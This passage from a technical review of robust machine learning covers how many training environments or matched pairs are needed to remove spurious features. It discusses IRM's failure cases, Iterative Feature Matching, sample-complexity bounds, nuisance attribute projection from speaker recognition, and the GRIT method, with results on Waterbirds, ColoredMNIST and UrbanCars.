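In general position, it takes r + 1 environments to find a class's r-dimensional shift subspace and one more to confirm that it is complete. This is because E environments give E − 1 independent differences until the subspace is exhausted. Once the differences for a class span fewer than E − 1 dimensions, more environments of the same kind will add nothing, but until then there may be more directions to find.

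Predictive invariance leaves similar ambiguities. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples with two features and 200 data points per environment. In one, two environments are compatible with using either the first feature alone or both features, and a third rules out using both. In another, the third environment rules out the single feature and leaves the pair, so a new environment can also show that a set of features is too small. Even many environments may not single out one set. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), any set that contains all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects passes the test. Invariance can then identify only the smallest such set, and only if the environments meet two separate conditions.

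### Reconciling the published counts

Wang and colleagues give three counts of the environments their algorithms need, in terms of the number of spurious dimensions d_s and the number of classes k. The counts differ because the algorithms extract different amounts of information from each environment. The last column of the table assumes 500 spurious dimensions and, where the number of classes matters, 100 classes with five directions each.

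| Information used | Assumption | Environments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of one class | Two classes that mirror each other | d_s + 1 | 501 |
| Means of k classes, pooled | Every class can move in every spurious direction | d_s/k + 1, rounded up | 6 |
| Means of each class separately | No class has more than r directions | r + 1 | 6 |
| Covariances of one class | The spurious noise level changes | 2 | 2 |

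In the mirrored model, r equals d_s and the second class adds no information, so the counting rule gives d_s + 1 environments. When k classes share the spurious directions but move independently, each environment after the first adds k differences instead of one, which gives the second count.

The second and third counts agree when every class has r directions and none overlap, because d_s is then kr. Otherwise they can differ a lot, and pooling helps only to the extent that the classes move in the same directions. If ten classes share the same five directions, pooling them can reveal the whole joint shift span with two environments, while analysing each class separately takes six. But if one class has five directions and the other nine never move, the pooled formula still gives two environments, although the moving class needs six, because the static classes contribute no differences.

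The argument that r + 1 environments are necessary assumes that only the means shift, so it is consistent with the count of two for covariances. Wang and colleagues note that no method can work with only one environment, because it contains no shift to observe.

### Why invariant risk minimization needs as many environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a function Φ that maps the input to features and a single classifier β on those features, without estimating a subspace. It picks the pair with the lowest average loss among those for which β is the best classifier on Φ(x) in every training environment. If a feature's relation to the label changes between environments, the best classifier should change too, so the constraint should exclude the feature. The constrained problem is hard to solve, so practical versions penalize the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect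 to β, which is zero when β is optimal there.

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed the exact IRM problem with unlimited data, for their mirrored two-class model and linear Φ. If E exceeds d_s, then under mild conditions every nontrivial solution that meets the constraint ignores the spurious features. If E is at most d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, some solution that meets the constraint uses spurious features and has a lower training loss than the optimal invariant predictor. Solving IRM exactly therefore gives a classifier that relies on spurious features.

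For example, suppose the invariant feature has mean 1 in the positive class, and two spurious features have means (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in another. The negative class has the opposite means, the classes are equally frequent, and all noise has variance 1. The best weights are (1, 3, 1) in the first environment and (1, 1, 3) in the second, so IRM cannot use all three features as they are. But the sum of the two spurious features has mean 4 in both environments. If Φ outputs the invariant feature and this sum, the best classifier is the same in both environments, with weights (1, 2, 2) on the original features.

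This classifier is right 99.9% of the time in both training environments, while the invariant feature alone gives 84.1%. In a new environment with spurious means (−3, −1), the classifier's accuracy is 1%. A third training environment with spurious means (2, −1) would have prevented this failure, because the sum of the spurious features has mean 1 there, which changes the best weights.

The general construction uses a vector p such that p·μ_e = cσ_e² for the same constant c in every environment, where μ_e is the mean of the spurious features and σ_e² their variance. The best weight on the feature p·z_e is twice its mean divided by its variance, which is 2c in every environment when p has length one. The condition on p gives one linear equation per environment, so there are E equations in d_s + 1 unknowns, the entries of p and c. They have a nonzero solution whenever E is at most d_s, and the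 solutions form a space of dimension d_s + 1 − E, which is the number of spurious directions that Φ can keep. When the noise is the same in all environments, p is a direction in which the spurious means do not differ, and IRM fails for the same reason as PCA on the class means. When the noise levels differ, IRM can keep a feature whose mean and variance both change, because only their ratio has to stay the same.

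A classifier can rely entirely on spurious features. In the example, the spurious sum alone is 99.8% accurate in training, so a classifier that ignores the invariant feature beats one that uses only that feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that purely spurious solutions exist whenever E is at most d_s and the spurious signal is strong enough. In their simulations, these solutions persisted until the number of environments was roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones.

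When Φ is nonlinear, even more than d_s environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a Φ that outputs only the invariant features near the training environments and all the features elsewhere. In high dimensions, a classifier using this Φ matches the optimal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, and its gradient penalty is exponentially small. In an environment moderately far from all the training ones, the classifier behaves like ERM, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on almost every example. The construction proves that the IRM penalty cannot rule out such a solution, but it does not prove that training a neural network would find one.

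Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that, on Gaussian data like Rosenfeld's, a linear classifier calibrated in more than 2d_s environments in general position gives every spurious feature zero weight. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. If patients with a predicted probability of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% of the time in another, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals. In the linear Gaussian case, calibration fixes the ratio between the difference in the score's class means and the score's variance, so each environment again contributes one equation.

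### Iterative Feature Matching

If the number of environments needed grows linearly with the number of spurious features, there may be too few hospitals, because spurious features probably outnumber them. Chen and colleagues showed that changes in covariance can reduce this growth to logarithmic, without the two-environment shortcut that they consider too brittle.

They keep the two mirrored classes but let the covariance of the d_s spurious features in environment e be

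Σ_e = Σ̄_e + G_e G_eᵀ.

The matrix Σ̄_e is arbitrary, even if an adversary chooses it. The entries of G_e are independent standard Gaussians, drawn afresh for each environment. This randomness prevents exact coincidences between environments from making a spurious direction look invariant. The d_c invariant features have the same covariance in every environment.

Iterative Feature Matching divides the training environments into disjoint groups. In each round, it takes a new group and looks for a projection that makes a class's covariance equal across the group's environments. If several projections do this, it keeps one with the highest dimension to avoid discarding invariant features. The next round starts from the projected features. When only d_c dimensions remain, the algorithm fits an ordinary classifier to them.

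Chen and colleagues motivate the rounds by counting parameters. A projection from d dimensions to d_c has about d_c × d entries, and each environment imposes about d_c × d_c equations on them. Finding the right projection by matching all environments at once would therefore take more than d/d_c environments. Removing only half of the spurious dimensions takes far fewer environments, because with high probability no projection that keeps more than half of them can equalize the random covariances across even a modest group. Starting from 512 spurious dimensions, nine rounds leave one, and a tenth removes it.

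The groups must be disjoint because each projection depends on the random covariances of the environments that produced it. A spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in a new one. By the theorem, with unlimited data per environment, the algorithm finds the optimal invariant predictor in O(log d_s) rounds, with a failure probability exponentially small in d_s. The total number of environments is closer to the square of log d_s, because in the proof the groups for the later rounds also grow with log d_s. The abstract gives the total as O(log d_s), which ignores the size of the groups. The constants are unknown, so the result is more useful for understanding how the number of environments grows than for planning data collection.

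#### Lower bounds for ERM and IRM

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the random covariances make the problem easy for every method. For ERM, they consider a linear classifier with accuracy of at least Φ(2‖μ_c‖/σ) in every training environment, where μ_c is the mean of the invariant features and σ is the smaller of two noise levels. The average score of the positive class in environment e is a + b_e, where a is the contribution of the invariant features and b_e that of the spurious features. The accuracy bound implies that a + b_e is at least 2a, so b_e is at least a. If the spurious means are reversed, the average score becomes a − b_e, which is zero or negative, so the classifier is wrong at least half the time.

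In the IRM example above, the threshold is Φ(2), or 97.7%. The classifier with 99.9% training accuracy exceeds it and fails when the means reverse. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for at most d_s environments, but the proof does not use that limit. The limit matters for whether such an accurate classifier exists, because with d_s or fewer independent means, some spurious direction always has a positive inner product with every mean.

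For IRM, they prove that with at most d_s environments and independent means, some nonzero vector u satisfies uᵀΣ_e u = u·μ_e in every environment. The mean of the feature u·z_e then equals its variance in each environment, so its best weight never changes. Each equation describes an ellipsoid through the origin in d_s dimensions. By a theorem from topology, d_s such surfaces meet in an even number of points if they cross cleanly. Since they all meet at the origin, they must also meet somewhere else. Random covariances do not help IRM because it still imposes only one equation per environment on such a feature.

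Iterative Feature Matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments in a test with three invariant features, 32 spurious features, 1,000 examples per environment and 3 to 15 environments. On handwritten digits with an added row of noise pixels, its matching stage would not have found features informative about the digit, because it does not use the classification loss. Chen and colleagues instead trained networks to classify and match covariances at the same time. Matching at several layers of decreasing width worked better than matching only at the last layer.

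### Measuring how different the environments are

The counts so far treat all environments as equally informative once they are in general position. With finite data, however, two nearly identical hospitals provide little more information than one. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) relates the number of samples needed to how much the environments differ. From here on, k is the dimension of the invariant subspace instead of the number of classes.

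In their model, the label is a number, and the feature space splits into a k-dimensional invariant subspace and a perpendicular spurious subspace of dimension d − k. The label depends on the invariant part in the same way in every environment, which is called predictive invariance. The separation γ measures how far environments move the spurious features. When the shift does not depend on the invariant features, γ is the largest difference in any one spurious feature's mean between two environments. In general, one computes the largest squared difference for each value of the invariant features, averages over those values and takes the square root.

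A large γ does not guarantee that the environments reveal every spurious direction. For that, Zhou and colleagues use the environment-difference matrix

F = Σ_(e<f) (μ_e − μ_f)(μ_e − μ_f)ᵀ,

which adds up the differences between all pairs of environments, and in particular its smallest eigenvalue. Suppose there are two spurious features. Environments with means (0, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0) have γ = 10, but the smallest eigenvalue of F is zero because nothing moves along the second axis. Environments with means (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5) have only γ = 5, but the smallest eigenvalue is 25 and both directions are visible.

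F is E² times the covariance of the environmental means, the matrix at the centre of ISR-Mean. Its rank is at most E − 1, so it can have full rank only with d − k + 1 environments or more. This is the counting rule again, with every direction outside the invariant subspace counted as spurious. Zhou and colleagues prove that full rank is sufficient, apart from exact coincidences, when environments change only the vector μ_e in the relation

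spurious features = μ_e × label + noise.

Fewer environments may be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. But if μ_e is the same in all environments, so is the data distribution, and no number of samples identifies the invariant subspace.

#### Error rates and the sample threshold

Let P and P̂ be the projections onto the true and the estimated invariant subspace, and measure the error by the sum of the squared entries of P̂ − P. With n examples in each of |E| environments, the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve is of order

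k(d − k)/(n|E|).

The numerator is the number of parameters that specify a k-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space. For 12 invariant dimensions out of 512, it is 6,000. The denominator is the total number of examples. The theorem assumes that the environments already differ enough to determine the subspace, so it does not imply that more examples from the same hospitals can replace environments. It also assumes that the problem is statistically well behaved near the solution.

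If the smallest eigenvalue of F is also at least a constant times γ², the dependence on the separation becomes explicit. The critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

k(d − k)/(|E|γ²).

With fewer than half this number, every method has a worst-case error above a fixed constant, while with more than twice this number, some method achieves an error of order k(d − k)/(n|E|γ²). Halving the differences between environments therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. Zhou and colleagues call this change in error a phase transition, but the theorem does not prove that it is sudden, because the upper bound just above the threshold is also a constant.

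The earlier formula for two class means has the same form. With a single shifted direction, the invariant subspace has d − 1 dimensions, so k(d − k) equals d − 1. In that formula, the squared tangent of the angle was also proportional to d − 1, and inversely proportional to the number of examples and the squared length of the shift. The number of features therefore affects how many examples each environment needs, but not how many environments are necessary.

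Far fewer samples are needed when the invariant directions are known to be individual features rather than arbitrary combinations of them. Zhou and colleagues show that searching all subsets of k features out of d then needs a total sample of order k log d, divided by the squared gap in score between the right subset and the others. For 12 features out of 512, k log d is about 75, compared with 6,000 parameters for a general subspace. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* also finds only a logarithmic dependence on the number of features when selecting among given ones. However, the individual features of a trained network rarely divide cleanly into invariant and environment-dependent ones.

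### When recovery is possible but slow

Searching all subsets of 12 features out of 512 would require checking about 6 × 10²³ subsets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no fast method can always replace such a search, provided that an assumption about a different problem holds. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem size.

They assume that some efficient procedure generates pairs (Z, Y) in which Y depends on the vector Z only through its inner product with a hidden vector v, most of whose entries are zero. A moderate number of samples is enough to score any candidate direction accurately, and v scores clearly higher than directions far from it. But no fast algorithm finds a direction that overlaps substantially with v.

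This becomes a problem with several environments after adding one spurious feature, W = μ_e Y + noise, whose coefficient μ_e differs between environments. Two environments are enough to make the line along v the only direction that is both invariant and predictive. An exhaustive search that rewards predictive power and penalizes differences between environments finds this line from a moderate number of samples. A fast algorithm that found it would also find v in the original problem, which would contradict the assumption.

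The result therefore depends entirely on that assumption. Hardness results for related problems motivate it, especially for finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues state that it does not follow from them. They also show that it fails in the simplest case, where the data are Gaussian and the covariance between Z and Y is a multiple of v, because averaging the products of Z and Y then gives a good estimate of v almost immediately. Their error rates are for a linear Gaussian model, so the result and the error rates apply to different kinds of data.

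This result is consistent with efficient spectral methods such as ISR-Mean, because the shifted direction in this construction is easy to find. The covariance between the label and the features differs between the two environments only in the entry for W, so subtracting one environment's covariance from the other's identifies the direction. The remaining features, Z, are all invariant, which already solves the problem if the invariant subspace is defined as the complement of the joint shift span. Zhou and colleagues, however, ask for the one predictive line within Z. Since (Z, Y) has the same distribution in every environment, finding that line would be just as hard with data from a single hospital. In the label-specific model with Gaussian noise, the corresponding step is an ordinary linear discriminant, which is easy to compute from the class means and the covariance.

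Zhou and colleagues list conditions under which efficient methods reach nearly the best possible error. One is that some easily computed matrix has a clear gap between its eigenvalues for spurious and invariant directions. The covariance of the class means satisfies this when the shifts are large compared with the sampling error. Another is that each spurious feature's correlation with the label varies visibly across environments, while the invariant features' correlations with it stay the same.

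### Experiments with synthetic data and images

The synthetic problems of Zhou and colleagues have 20 features, four of them invariant, and four environments unless otherwise stated. Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. The search is practical at this size because there are only 4,845 subsets to check. As Zhou and colleagues point out, these problems do not implement the hard construction, so the results illustrate a gap between particular algorithms.

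Of the factors varied, the separation γ had the largest effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. Random guessing would also give 20% when selecting four features out of 20. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%, and a tenfold increase in the signal-to-noise ratio raised it from 75% to 93%.

They also trained networks on ColoredMNIST (handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label), CelebA and Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy with low and high "diversity". The last column is for Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss on the worst of the listed groups.

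| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% | not reported |
| CelebA | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% | 85% → 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% | 79% → 87% |

"Diversity" in these experiments is a proxy for γ. For ColoredMNIST, it is the difference between training environments in how often the link between colour and label is broken, set to 0 or 0.8. This measure is reasonably close to γ. For CelebA and Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues instead reduced the strength of a spurious correlation shared by the environments from 0.9 to 0. That removes much of the shortcut, so accuracy should rise even if the environments do not differ. ERM, which ignores environment labels, gained more than IRM on both datasets (13 points against 8 on CelebA, and 16 against 12 on Waterbirds). These gains are therefore weak evidence that differences between environments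 help a method find invariant features.

The ColoredMNIST results are also not a clean test, because IRM beat ERM by seven points even at zero diversity, where, according to the theory, the environments contain no information about which features are invariant. The effect of sample size is clearer. At a diversity of 0.4, IRM reached 72% accuracy on the shifted test data with 500 training images and 91% with 2,000, compared with 82% and 93% for a network trained on grey images.

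For new datasets, Zhou and colleagues suggest training a network with ERM and measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across environments. They use the median over features as an estimate of diversity. Both this median and worst-group accuracy rose between the two settings of each dataset, with the median going from 0.12 to 0.45 on ColoredMNIST, from 0.18 to 0.38 on CelebA and from 0.22 to 0.42 on Waterbirds. But the median works poorly when environments shift only a few features, a problem that the eigenvalues of the class means do not have. For example, if 20 of 512 features shift strongly and the rest are stable, the median is close to zero however informative the environments are.

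### A few very different environments or many similar ones

Suppose a class can shift in two directions. One developer has data from three hospitals, with shifts of (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) in units of the noise. Another has data from 30 hospitals, whose shifts vary independently in both directions with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the class means along their least variable direction is 1 for the three hospitals and 0.09 for the 30. Since the error depends on this variance multiplied by the total number of examples, the second developer needs about 11 times as much data to estimate the least variable direction equally well. If the three hospitals supply 1,000 examples each, the 30 must supply about 1,100 each. If the 30 hospitals differed only along one line, the second developer could not estimate the other direction with any amount of data from them.

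The advantage of the three hospitals disappears if the class can shift in ten directions, because their means can reveal at most two. Thirty hospitals can reveal all ten, given enough data. They also show much better how large ordinary shifts are, which matters for a classifier designed for shifts of limited size. If a 31st hospital is similar to the first thirty, there is only a 1 in 31 chance that its shift along a given direction exceeds the largest already seen.

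Large differences between hospitals are useful only if they come from changes the classifier should ignore, not from differences between patients. If a developer can add only one more hospital, a good choice is one with similar patients but a scanner or staining method that none of the others use.

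## Finding the shifted directions from matched pairs of examples

A developer can keep the patients exactly the same by scanning every slide twice, on two different scanners. The two images form a *matched pair*, because they have the same content and only the circumstances differ. Two photographs of one bird against different backgrounds are another example. Let x and x′ be the features of the two members. In the label-specific model, subtraction cancels μ_y, as it did for class means, and leaves

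x − x′ = B_y(u − u′) + (ε − ε′),

where u and u′ are the shifts under the two circumstances. The first term lies in the shift subspace of the class. The second is small if most of the noise comes from the object itself, since both members then share it. For two unrelated tumour patches, the second term has twice the noise variance of a single patch.

If the mean features of tumour images differ between two hospitals, the cause may be the scanners or the patients. Matched pairs remove this ambiguity, because a difference between two scans of the same tissue can only come from the scanning.

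Matched pairs can still be subject to the rule that finding r directions takes at least r + 1 environments. If three hospitals scan the same thousand slides, and each hospital shifts all its tumour patches by one vector, the differences between matched patches span at most two directions. More directions appear only if the circumstances vary from pair to pair, as when every bird gets a new background. Finding r directions then takes at least r pairs, which are usually much easier to collect than data from r + 1 hospitals.

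### Nuisance attribute projection

Speaker recognition has used this idea for two decades. A verification system has to decide whether a recording comes from the claimed speaker, even if that person has changed telephones. The class is the speaker, and the circumstance is the telephone line or microphone. Nuisance attribute projection (NAP), which Bai and colleagues trace to a 2005 paper by Solomonoff, Campbell and Boardman, estimates the directions in which recordings of the same speaker differ and projects them out. *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification* (Karam and Campbell, 2009) describes NAP as a way to remove nuisance variability from systems that compare speakers with support vector machines, which are classifiers that maximize the margin between classes.

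*Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026) applies this method to multilingual speakers. For each speaker recorded in at least two languages, it computes the mean feature vector in each language and subtracts one mean from the other. It then projects out 30 directions estimated from these differences, so that a change of language has less effect on voice comparisons.

NAP removes the same subspace for all speakers because the system must later verify people who were not in the training data, and it has no estimates of their individual shift subspaces.

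Within-class covariance normalization (WCCN) shrinks the nuisance directions instead of deleting them, dividing each direction by its standard deviation within speakers. NAP and WCCN start from the same within-speaker covariance matrix and differ only in what they do with its eigenvectors. *NAP and WCCN* (Kajarekar and Stolcke, 2007) compared the two methods and found that WCCN was more sensitive to the choice of background speakers, the people who serve as negative examples.

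### A penalty on disagreement within a group

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen leave the features as they are and change the training objective. Their method, CoRe (conditional variance regularization), groups training examples that share both a class and an identity, such as several photographs of one person wearing glasses. It minimizes

average loss + λ × average variance of the score within a group.

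A group with one member has zero variance, so most of the training data can remain ungrouped. For a pair with scores f and f′, the variance is (f − f′)²/4. If the score is linear with weight vector w, the variance equals (w·δ)²/4, where δ is the difference between the two feature vectors, so the penalty discourages leakage along δ.

In the linear style model used to analyze CoRe, the members of a group differ only in style. As λ and the sample size grow, CoRe's worst-case loss converges to the lowest that any classifier of this form can achieve. The theorem requires the number of grouped examples, not counting one per group, to be at least the number of style dimensions, q. This is because an infinite penalty forces w·δ to be zero for the difference δ between each pair, and it takes q independent differences to ensure that w doesn't depend on any of the q style dimensions.

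A finite λ corresponds to shifts of limited size, much as γ does in anchor regression. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove this for a variant that penalizes the standard deviation of the loss within groups. Suppose ξ is the average squared size of the future shift, in units of the style variation within groups. Then the penalized loss with weight √ξ matches the worst-case loss to first order when both the shift and the variation within groups are small.

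Their 2017 experiments show how much the choice of pairs matters. In the task of detecting glasses when their link with image quality is reversed, grouping photographs of the same person reduced the error from 65% to 28%. Grouping each photograph with a copy of itself at a different quality reduced it to 13%, because nothing else varied within the pair. Adding the same copies to the training data without the penalty did not help, since low quality still went together with glasses. In a simpler task with drawings of stick figures, 50 pairs among 20,000 images reduced the error from 41% to 9%.

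Two examples need more in common than their class to make a useful pair. When classifying images as men or women, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried grouping all images of the same class. This did not improve performance on the shifted test set, probably because most variation within a class is unrelated to the shift.

### Estimating the subspace with GRIT

GRIT, short for Geometric Robustness Invariant Training, combines the projection of NAP with an analysis of how many pairs it needs. Bai and colleagues compute the features of both members of each pair with a frozen network and take the difference δ_j. From k differences they form the *pair covariance*

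Σ̃ = (1/k) Σ_j δ_j δ_jᵀ.

They find its eigenvectors, project the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues out of all features, and fit a classifier to what remains. They choose r on validation data and apply the same projection at test time. The classifier can be trained with ERM or any other objective.

Unlike ordinary PCA, this calculation does not subtract the average difference first. When every difference runs from land to water, the average is the best single estimate of the background direction, and subtracting it would discard that estimate.

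In the running example, suppose the first class moves two units along axis 1 in half the pairs, and the second class moves two units along axis 2 in the other half. The pair covariance is then diagonal with entries 2, 2 and 0. Removing the two directions with nonzero entries leaves axis 3, as it should.

Individual pairs can be imperfect. The leading eigenvectors span exactly the joint shift span if the covariance has no cross terms between that span and the invariant subspace, and if its smallest eigenvalue inside the span exceeds the largest one outside. Noise of equal variance in all directions adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so on average it does not change which eigenvectors lead. Uneven noise can change this, however many pairs there are. If the second class moves only half a unit in its pairs, and small changes in the objects add a mean square of 0.2 along axis 3, the diagonal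 entries become 2, 0.125 and 0.2. GRIT with r = 2 then removes axis 3, the only invariant direction, and keeps axis 2.

### How leakage raises the risk in a new environment

Bai and colleagues assume predictive invariance, so only two things can change in a new environment. The shifted features can move, and the distribution of the projected features can change, for example because a hospital sees more borderline tumours.

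To separate the two, they imagine an intermediate environment. Its labels and projected features have the same joint distribution as in training, but its shifted features behave as in the new environment. Let C(w) be the difference in risk between this environment and the new one, where risk means average logistic loss. Then

risk in new environment ≤ risk in training + C(w) + ρ × length of the leakage of w,

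provided that the root-mean-square shift in any direction is at most ρ. The last term has this form because a shift v changes the score by w·v, and the logistic loss never changes faster than the score.

With leakage of length 0.1 and ρ = 5, the last term is 0.5, which is large given that a classifier that always predicts 50% has a logistic loss of 0.69. For a classifier that exactly minimizes the training risk under GRIT's constraint, Bai and colleagues lower the term from a to a/2 + a²/8, or 0.28 here. Pairs can reduce only the leakage, so a change in the mix of patients can still raise the risk through C(w).

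### How many pairs are enough

Suppose that each observed difference is a vector in the joint shift span plus independent noise of variance σ² in each of d features. Let g be the smallest positive eigenvalue of the covariance of the noise-free differences. It measures the strength of the signal in the direction that the pairs cover least. With high probability, the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and the true subspace is at most a constant times

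(σ/√g + σ²/g) √(d/k) + (σ²/g)(d/k).

This expression omits a small term for the confidence level. If GRIT removes the correct number of directions, its risk in a new environment exceeds the training risk of the best leakage-free classifier by at most C(w) plus a multiple of this expression. The multiple grows with the sizes of the shift and the weights. The theorem assumes unlimited labelled data, so the only sampling error comes from the pairs.

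The direction with the weakest signal determines the error. If the noise is small, halving the error takes four times as many pairs or a signal twice as long in that direction. Adding thousands of pairs that vary only the background does not improve the estimate of a second factor that the collection barely covers. For a fixed total squared length of the differences, the error bound is lowest when the pairs cover all the directions equally.

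Bai and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be made much tighter. They construct data for which, with probability at least 1/64, GRIT's excess risk is at least a constant times the bound's main term. If the noise is Gaussian and the number of directions is known and small enough, no other method of estimating the subspace from the pairs has a worst-case squared error lower than GRIT's by more than a constant factor.

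They tested these predictions on handwritten digits with two added colour cues. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time in training, and both reversed in the test data. They constructed the 96 features so that the two shifted directions were known exactly. With 256 pairs, σ = 0.1 and g = 1, the measured error of the subspace was 0.064. The leading term of the formula, 0.1 × √(96/256), gives 0.061 without adjusting any constant. With 4,096 pairs, the error fell to 0.016 and accuracy rose to 80.0%, close to the 80.3% achieved by removing the true subspace.

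Weak coverage of one cue greatly reduced accuracy. With 256 pairs, reducing g from 1 to 1/64 lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 3.4%, even though the pairs still varied both cues and varied the other one as strongly as before.

### Removing too few or too many directions

If the joint shift span has r* dimensions and GRIT removes only r of them, at least r* − r dimensions remain available to the classifier. Any leakage into these dimensions allows some new environment to push the error towards 100%. Bai and colleagues construct a case with unlimited, noise-free pairs in which the leftover direction predicts the label almost perfectly in training, but the relationship reverses in a new environment. The fitted classifier's error rises from ε in training to 1 − ε in the new environment, for arbitrarily small ε. A classifier without leakage has an error of 25% in both.

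The harm from removing extra directions usually grows more gradually. It depends on how much weight the best leakage-free classifier gives them, and is zero if that weight is zero. When the shifted directions are known exactly, training risk increases by at most L²h²/8, where h is the length of the weight vector's component along the extra directions and L² is the largest mean square of the features in any direction. With L = 1 and h = 0.2, the increase is at most 0.005. Removing a few directions too many is therefore safer than removing too few, unless one of the extra directions carries much of the signal, like axis 3 in the running example.

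### Exact projection or a penalty

A penalty on prediction differences uses the same pair covariance in a different way. For a linear score it equals

λ wᵀΣ̃w = λ Σ_a λ_a (û_a·w)²,

where û_a is an eigenvector and λ_a its eigenvalue. GRIT in effect puts an infinite penalty on the r leading eigenvectors and none on the others.

Two collections of pairs with covariances diag(4, 1) and diag(9, 1) have the same leading direction, so for r = 1 GRIT imposes the same constraint in both cases, w₁ = 0. The penalty, however, changes from λ(4w₁² + w₂²) to λ(9w₁² + w₂²). If the variance of 1 along the second axis is only noise, the penalty also discourages the classifier from using a harmless feature.

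More pairs do not remove this side effect. As k grows, the pair covariance settles at the noise-free covariance plus σ² in every direction, so the penalty always includes λσ²‖w‖². Let w* be the best leakage-free classifier. The theorem of Bai and colleagues for the penalty bounds the excess risk by C(w), a term for sampling error, and

λσ²‖w*‖²/2 + ρ²/(8λ(g + σ²)).

The first part is the cost of shrinking useful weights, and the second comes from the remaining leakage. Raising λ increases one and lowers the other. At the best λ, their sum is

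½ρ‖w*‖ · σ/√(g + σ²),

which does not depend on the number of pairs. With ρ = 2, ‖w*‖ = 1, σ = 0.1 and g = 1, it is about 0.10. The corresponding term for GRIT shrinks towards zero as one over the square root of k.

This compares two upper bounds, and the penalty can do better than its bound. Bai and colleagues show that, for a fixed training distribution whose best classifier has no leakage, the harm from a small penalty is proportional to λ². They also construct a family of distributions in which the harm is proportional to λ, so no λ² bound can hold in general.

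A penalty can work better than GRIT when there are few pairs, because GRIT relies entirely on the estimated subspace, even when the estimate is poor. On the digits with two colour cues, the penalty reached 63.8% with 64 pairs, while GRIT reached 60.5%. With 4,096 pairs, GRIT led 80.0% to 71.4%. This larger gap may be partly due to the settings, because the penalty's strength reached the highest available value in nine of the ten runs.

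### Results with features from a pretrained network

For the main comparison in the October 2026 version of the paper, Bai and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to 512 frozen features from CLIP, a network OpenAI trained on images and their captions.

In ColoredMNIST-INV, the label is whether a handwritten digit is at least five, but 25% of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour does not match the label in 10% and 20% of cases in the two training environments and in 90% at test time. Each of the 256 pairs shows the same digit in both colours. Waterbirds-INV has 4,795 training images and 240 pairs, each showing one bird on land and on water. Every method trained on both members of these pairs as ordinary labelled images, so any advantage of GRIT comes from using the information about which images are paired.

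Bai and colleagues combined GRIT and the penalty with eight training objectives. The table shows four of them, including risk distribution matching, which makes the distribution of losses similar across environments. The figures are test accuracy for the digits and worst-group accuracy for the birds, averaged over ten runs.

| Objective | Digits: alone | Penalty | GRIT | Birds: alone | Penalty | GRIT |
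|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| IRM | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 47.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| Risk distribution matching | 40.0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 52.8% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| Group DRO | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

GRIT improved all eight objectives on both datasets and beat the penalty in 15 of the 16 settings, all but risk distribution matching on the birds. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. With Group DRO on the birds, the gap of about a quarter of a point is within the variation between runs. Group DRO already uses information about which birds appear on the unusual background, so the pairs add little. On the digits, the choice of objective hardly matters after the projection, since all eight reach between 67.6% and 70.3%.

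#### Two spurious features at once

UrbanCars is a set of composite images for telling city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and a second object beside the car each match the label 95% of the time. Bai and colleagues split 256 pairs into those that change only the background and those that change only the second object. They include ERM, which uses no pairs, for comparison.

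| Pairs used by GRIT | Background reversed | Object reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| 256 object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

With background pairs alone, accuracy on images with a reversed object fell below that of ERM, probably because the classifier relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background. Mixing background and object pairs avoided this. Background differences had almost four times the average squared length of object differences, but balancing the pairs by total squared length instead of number did not help further. A collection with 202 object pairs and 54 background pairs, which roughly equalized the totals, reached only 67.9% accuracy in the worst group.

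Much of the advantage of mixing depends on the validation data. For the results above, Bai and colleagues chose r and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images that include every combination of car, background and object. When they instead weighted these images by how often each combination appears in training, the mixed pairs reached 51.7%, against 49.3% for background pairs and 44.0% for object pairs. A developer who has no examples in which the spurious relation fails should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

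The shifts in CLIP's features also spanned far more than two directions. In a larger collection, it took 151 directions to account for 90% of the squared length of the background differences and 166 for the object differences. The two sets of leading directions overlapped strongly, so causes that a person sees as separate need not correspond to separate directions in a network.

### Estimating one subspace per class

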